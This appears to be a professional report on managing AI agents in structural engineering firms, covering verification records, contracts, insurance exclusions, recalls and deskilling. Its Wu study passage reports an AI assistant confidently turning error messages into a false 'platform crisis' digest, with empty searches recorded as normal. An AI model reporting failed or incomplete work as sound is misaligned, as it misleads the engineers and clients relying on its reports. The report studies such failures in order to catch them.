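| Inputs and sources | Height 3.0 m: site survey, 14 September. Fill 18 kN/m³, friction angle 30°, base friction 0.5: ground report, revision C. Lorries 10 kPa: client's letter, 21 September |
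| Test | Hand calculation from these sources, completed before opening the agent's result |
| Push on the wall | Fill: ½ × ⅓ × 18 × 3² = 27 kN. Lorries: ⅓ × 10 × 3 = 10 kN. Total 37 kN per metre |
| Resistance | 124 kN of wall and soil × 0.5 = 62 kN per metre |
| Result | 62 / 37 = 1.68, above the required 1.5. The agent's revision A gave 2.30 because it omitted the lorries; corrected in revision B |
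| Not covered | Overturning, pressure under the base and reinforcement. See calculations 15 to 17 |
| Verifier | K.L., licensed engineer, who took no part in the draft. 5 October, 40 minutes |
| Accepted for sealing | R.M., 6 October |

The ⅓ is the share of the vertical pressure that sand with this friction angle passes sideways to a wall that can move slightly. Revision A would also have passed, since 2.30 is above 1.5, and so would the corrected wall. The record is therefore the only evidence of the omission. From it, the firm knows that this agent can leave out a load given in a letter, and the drawing number makes the result easier to trace if somebody later has to recall it.

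The line on what the test didn't cover refers readers to the other calculations. Without it, they could think that one sliding check was enough to clear the whole wall. The line may still worry a firm's lawyer, because an opponent could quote it in court. Legal 500 notes that a missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work, though it leaves the firm relying on memory. STRUCTURE magazine says that about one in four engineering firms will receive a claim this year, and that the outcome depends on whether the firm can prove it followed a reasonable process. A record completed after the claim arrives does little to prove this.

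Record-keeping has to continue after construction if somebody changes the conditions. In another of Naser's examples, sensors in an office building produce a daily index of the risk that a column will punch through its floor slab. If the index passes 0.65 under an unusual load, such as heavy equipment, the staff must call the engineer. Moving furniture causes too many alerts, so the engineer raises the limit to 0.70. In one version of the example, the engineer revises the written protocol, applies the new limit only to short spikes, and keeps the rule about unusual loads. In the other, the engineer emails the new number.

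A conference then brings in heavy displays, and the index reaches 0.68. The staff with the protocol call the engineer, while those with the email do nothing. Both groups have the same number, but the email omitted the conditions attached to it. An agent that summarises maintenance instructions could also omit such conditions.

### Contract clauses

According to Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026), none of the construction industry's standard contract templates has provisions on responsible AI use or on who pays when it goes wrong. Legal 500 therefore suggests clauses for the parties to add. Some are fairly easy for a design firm to accept, such as keeping confidential data out of public AI tools and stating that AI doesn't lower the standard of care, but others need more thought.

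One clause prohibits all AI use except what an attached list authorises. Many programs engineers already own now include AI features, so a firm could breach this clause by opening its usual drawing software after an update. The list should describe tasks, such as "drafting calculations for review", and someone should check it against the software the firm uses.

Another clause requires a label on every deliverable that contains AI output, stating that the user has reviewed it for errors. If nearly every document carries the label, readers will learn little from it. A false label is worse than none because the firm has claimed in writing a review that never took place. Clients would learn more from a reference to the verification record.

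The indemnity clause carries the most financial risk. As suggested, it would require the firm to cover another party's losses from the firm's use of AI, including errors in the output, even if the firm wasn't negligent. Professional liability insurance usually covers negligence but excludes liabilities a firm accepts by contract beyond what the law would impose anyway. A firm that checked the work competently and still missed an error could therefore owe money that its insurer won't pay. Limiting the indemnity to negligent use of AI would remove most of this uninsured liability.

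Legal 500 also advises keeping the clauses consistent, so that the party responsible for verifying the output is also liable for it. If the contractor's agent changes a connection and the engineer has three days to approve it, the contract should specify whether the contractor or the engineer must recalculate it.

### AI exclusions in insurance

Many property and casualty insurers have issued standardised AI exclusions for policies that renew on or after 1 January 2026, according to Legal 500. A design firm usually has at least two liability policies, and an AI exclusion affects each very differently. General liability covers injuries and property damage from the firm's ordinary operations, along with some advertising claims, but for engineers and architects it often excludes professional services. Professional liability, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers claims over negligent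 design and advice.

| Event | Policy that would usually apply | Effect of an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation settles because the agent used the wrong clay strength | Professional liability | Serious if it is in this policy; probably none if it is only in the general liability policy |
| AI-written text on the firm's website copies a competitor's advertisement | General liability | The firm may have to pay the claim itself |
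| An agent deletes a client's maintenance records | Professional liability or cyber insurance, depending on the wording | Check both policies |

A manager who hears that the firm's insurance "now excludes AI" should ask which policy has the exclusion. Wrongly assuming that the firm is covered is the more expensive mistake. A broker may confirm that the general liability policy has no AI exclusion, but claims over a wrong calculation usually fall under professional liability. Legal 500 recommends that contracts require written confirmation for both types of policy. A policy that excludes claims "arising out of" AI use might not cover a claim over a drawing on which the agent only renumbered the sheets.

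Legal 500 reports that professional liability insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and may ask for evidence of how they check its output. Verification records can help a firm answer, but what the insurer pays still depends on the policy's terms. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal, a firm could lose its cover for a wall design it sealed in 2026. The firm should read the exclusions at every renewal, even after it stops using AI.

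## Finding and correcting errors after the work is issued

If a firm receives a claim over a retaining wall and an AI agent drafted the calculation, the firm has to examine that wall and also check its other projects for the same mistake, including projects nobody has complained about.

### One fault in many projects

Suppose a firm issues 240 projects, and each project's own engineer has a 1% chance of making a serious error in it. The firm can expect two or three faulty projects and will almost never have more than seven. If all 240 instead rely on one template that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is the same, but there is a 99% chance that no project is faulty and a 1% chance that all of them are. Several years without a problem are therefore weak evidence that the template is right.

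Conventional software already causes errors of this kind. In April, CROSS (2026), a confidential scheme for reporting structural and fire safety problems, published a report from someone who had found wrong data for a steel section in an analysis program's database. Any project that used those data could contain the error. In *Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*, a thread on Autodesk's forum, a user claims that the program Robot overstates the area of some hollow columns by about 10%. The claim is unconfirmed, and the two figures being compared could be for columns made to different standards.

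A 10% error can stay hidden for a long time. A column calculated to use 80% of its strength would really use 88%, which is acceptable. A column calculated to use 95% would really use about 105%, but safety factors would probably keep it standing, so the firm would not learn of the error from a failure.

Outdated design software may also be giving incorrect and potentially unsafe results, according to a concern published by CROSS (2025). A firm that skips updates keeps bugs the supplier has already fixed. With an AI agent, the supplier may replace the model overnight while the firm's reference library stays out of date. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, notes that a tool for the first-generation Eurocodes may need retiring when the second generation takes effect.

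Repeated errors are sometimes easier to see from outside the firm. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) includes a 2016 report in which a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in design software. Building control officers see many submissions, whereas a checker who sees only one would probably take the error for an isolated slip. A firm can look for repeated errors itself by keeping a single list of those its checkers find, with the tool and version beside each.

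A wrong steel section is fairly easy to trace, because someone can search the drawings for its name. A language model's error may appear in some runs and not in others. If a model leaves out a load in one run out of five, an engineer who reruns a faulty job five times has a 33% chance of seeing no error, and may wrongly dismiss the original error as a one-off. The supplier may also have withdrawn the faulty version, so nobody can rerun it. The firm then has to treat every job of that type as suspect until someone has checked it.

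### The public record so far

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed a structural, ground or electrical failure to an AI system's engineering work. There also seems to be no published case of a licensing board disciplining an engineer or architect over AI output, or of a court holding a design firm liable for it. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Each American state board publishes its own orders, so a case could easily go unnoticed. Many claims are settled privately, and a building that an AI agent helped design in 2025 may still be under construction.

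Confidential reports are a likely place to find early evidence of AI-related errors, because people can describe a mistake without exposing their firm. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, explains that CROSS edits and anonymises each report, then adds comments from an expert panel. It has published over 1,000 reports in twenty years. The American branch also puts each report through a legal review, according to ASCE (2021). The Institution of Civil Engineers picked out 20 reports, none of which concerns AI, but these are at most 2% of the total.

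Livesey describes an error that an AI agent could easily repeat. To save time, someone modelled masonry walls as thin concrete walls, so the software treated them as stiff beams and calculated too little reinforcement for the slab supporting them. The contractor built the slab with less than half the reinforcement it needed, and the slab cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation. An agent that learned this shortcut from an old project file could use it in every model it built.

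These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because reporting is voluntary. Reporters may also be mistaken. In Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170*, for example, a reporter objects that a widely used program combines snow and wind on roofs with other imposed loads, which the Eurocode doesn't require. That would normally make a roof stronger than necessary, though the reporter also doubts some of the program's load factors.

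Regulators have disciplined lawyers for AI errors. In August the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney after an AI system invented citations to a patent's own records rather than to case law. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes this as the office's first such order. An engineering agent could similarly invent citations to a ground report. Mondaq's *Fake AI Citations Strike In A Construction Lawsuit* describes a dispute involving the construction company Fluor, but the alleged errors were also in a legal brief, not a design.

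Outsiders have also found AI errors in consultants' reports. According to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), researchers at GPTZero found faulty citations in four reports by PwC Middle East. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Outsiders would find it harder to catch an error in an engineering design, because very few of them could recalculate a firm's beams, while anyone can look up a footnote in a public report.

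The clearest public account of money lost through AI advice on an engineering choice comes from Waterline Development, a desalination start-up. The company chose carbon cloth as an electrode material after consulting academic papers and language models, including ChatGPT and Grok. It then spent four months and $200,000 finding that carbon cloth wouldn't work beyond pilot scale and that cast carbon would be better, according to Briefly's *Water company spins out homegrown AI after LLMs failed it*.

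The story comes from an interview with The Register, a technology news site. The Daily Perspective's *Water startup forced to build own AI after models cost $200k* (2026) retells it and attributes the loss to the models' recommendations, which is a little too simple because carbon cloth was also common in the academic literature the company had read. The company has since built an AI product that compares several models' answers, so it has a commercial reason to tell the story. The $200,000 also paid for the testing that exposed the mistake, whereas a firm that designs foundations seldom gets a pilot stage in which to find one.

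### Errors that automated tests missed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over about eight weeks in a single AI personal assistant, an agent system that runs around 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% were found because a person read the output and noticed something odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the failures.

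In one of these failures, a faulty character in source material caused an error, and the error messages got into the notes a language model was summarising. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. An agent that writes monthly summaries of groundwater readings could similarly report a broken data connection as a change in the groundwater.

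Engineering firms can't expect to match the 70% figure. Wu built the system, was its only operator, and admits to perhaps being unusually attentive. The study also left out failures that the tests caught straight away, so it doesn't measure how useful the tests were overall. Wu classified the failures with an AI collaborator, which also drafted the paper. Even so, the study shows that a system can pass a long list of tests while producing wrong output for weeks.

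Wu deliberately broke parts of the system to see whether the checks would react, and found 67 checks that had run no code for months and passed every time. In another case, someone added a missing line to one script, and two days later an automated tool put the same fault into eight others. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, but the ones added afterwards would have mostly or fully blocked a repeat of 13.

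Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would. An engineering firm could have someone read a recently issued package as if they had to build from it. Contractors already read packages this way and send questions when a drawing doesn't make sense. If three contractors on different projects ask about the same kind of detail, the firm should look for a shared cause.

### Recalling issued work

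IStructE recommends that firms have a way to report concerns about AI, shut down unsafe tools, and track projects where related errors may have gone unnoticed. A recall procedure can do this in six steps:

1. Stop using the tool for that task once someone confirms an error that could hurt people and could be in other projects. Any engineer can call the stop, but only the engineer in charge of the tool can lift it. Hold the packages awaiting issue and keep a copy of the faulty version.
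2. Find out from the version log when that version was in use. The log needs the date of every change to the model, its instructions, the templates and the reference tables.
3. Search the verification records for projects in which the agent did this task between those dates.
4. Rank the projects by how many people a failure could hurt and how soon it could happen.
5. Re-check each project from its source documents, without the agent.
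6. Notify the clients and issue corrected drawings.

The search can also fail without anyone noticing. In the longest failure Wu reports, the diagnostic tools didn't have permission to read what they were inspecting, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. If an agent searches 240 project folders but can't open 12 of them, it has to list those 12 instead of reporting no matches.

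Engineers who check the most dangerous work first should still stop a less dangerous error if a phone call is enough to do it. If a contractor is about to pour concrete from a doubtful drawing, an engineer can spend five minutes asking them to wait, and then start on the more dangerous building that is already occupied.

The re-check also has to cover the cause of the error. PwC told the Financial Times that it was updating a limited number of citations, but didn't address how the errors had got in. If an agent misread one row of a scanned steel table, someone has to correct that row and compare the others with the original.

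In the notice, the firm should identify the drawing, describe the error, and tell the client what to do now and when to expect the next update. The firm should also contact its insurer promptly, because policies often set conditions on reporting problems and admitting liability. The firm shouldn't play down the agent's part in the error. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026), a lawyer received a six-month suspension for AI-invented material in a brief and for false statements to the court about his use of AI.

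### A recall across 240 projects

The agent that left the lorries out of the warehouse wall calculation may also have left out loads on earlier projects where clients gave them only in letters. Suppose the firm has issued 240 projects since it began using the agent, 90 of them with the current version. The table uses assumed hours to compare the work of a recall with and without records.

| Stage | With records | Without records |
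|---|---|---|
| Projects to consider | 90, from the version log | 240 |
| Finding out what the agent did | 90 × 5 minutes = 7.5 hours | 240 × 2 hours = 480 hours |
| Projects where it drafted the loads, or may have | 36 | 60 |
| Reading the letters and emails | 36 × 1 hour = 36 hours | 60 × 1 hour = 60 hours |
| Projects with a load that appears only there | 14 | 23 |
| Recalculating | 14 × 4 hours = 56 hours | 23 × 4 hours = 92 hours |
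| Total | About 100 hours | 632 hours |

Without records, engineers have to open every file and ask the people who worked on it. They rule out 180 projects but can't rule out another 24 in which the faulty version did no work, because nobody can remember whether it was used. The supplier's release dates might narrow the search if the fault is in the model, but not if it is in the firm's own template.

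Two engineers working 35 hours a week would finish in about a week and a half with records and nine weeks without. The delay matters more than the cost, because the most dangerous wall could be in the last file they open. A firm without records can reduce this risk by starting with the projects where a failure would hurt the most people. Even a firm with records should open a few of the projects it has ruled out, in case the records are wrong.

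Suppose the engineers find a finished wall whose design omitted the load from lorries. Its calculated factor of safety against sliding was 1.70. The fill pushes on the wall with 27 kN per metre and the lorries add 10 kN per metre, so the real factor is 1.70 × 27/37 = 1.24. This is below the required 1.5 but above 1, so the wall is probably still standing. The client can restore the factor to 1.70 by keeping lorries at least 3 metres from the wall until a contractor strengthens it.

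The firm should then report the case to CROSS and to the tool's supplier, because other firms may be using the same model and won't know to look for the error unless they are told. CROSS also issues Safety Alerts for significant concerns, according to IStructE.

### Juniors who no longer do the basic work

Recalculating 14 walls without the agent takes engineers who know how to do it. IStructE warns that firms which give AI the tasks graduates used to do may be deskilling their younger engineers. It proposes keeping these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process.

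IStructE gives no evidence for the loss of skill or for the remedy. The ACEC Research Institute's *Real Risk of AI Isn’t Technology. It’s the Org Chart* (2026) reports that interviews with 21 industry leaders pointed to engineering judgement and institutional knowledge as important for responsible AI use, but interviews can't show whether either is declining. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK* describes a staircase connection whose calculation contained a basic mistake about how a steel plate bends. The design team's structural engineer and the certifying engineer both missed it. The person who reported it blamed weak understanding of first principles and overreliance on software. The case shows that poor checking skills can be a problem without AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes them worse.

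The remedy is plausible because someone who has sized fifty beams by hand has a good idea of what a reasonable answer looks like. But graduates who never see the agent's work won't learn how it goes wrong, which they will need to know when they become checkers. IStructE doesn't discuss this drawback.

A firm could instead have graduates do the calculation by hand, then open the agent's version and explain every difference. This takes longer than only calculating or only checking, so the firm could limit it to a graduate's first few jobs of each type. To decide when a graduate is ready to use the agent directly, the firm can have them check a package without AI tools and see whether they find ten planted errors, including some omissions. Senior engineers should take a similar test every year or so, because they may lose skills they no longer use.

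The same test could provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a firm randomly assigns 20 graduates either to work by hand first or to start with the agent. If the first group finds 75 of its 100 planted errors after a year and the second finds 60, the firm would have a reason to prefer working by hand first. The result wouldn't settle the question, because one or two unusually good graduates could account for much of the gap.
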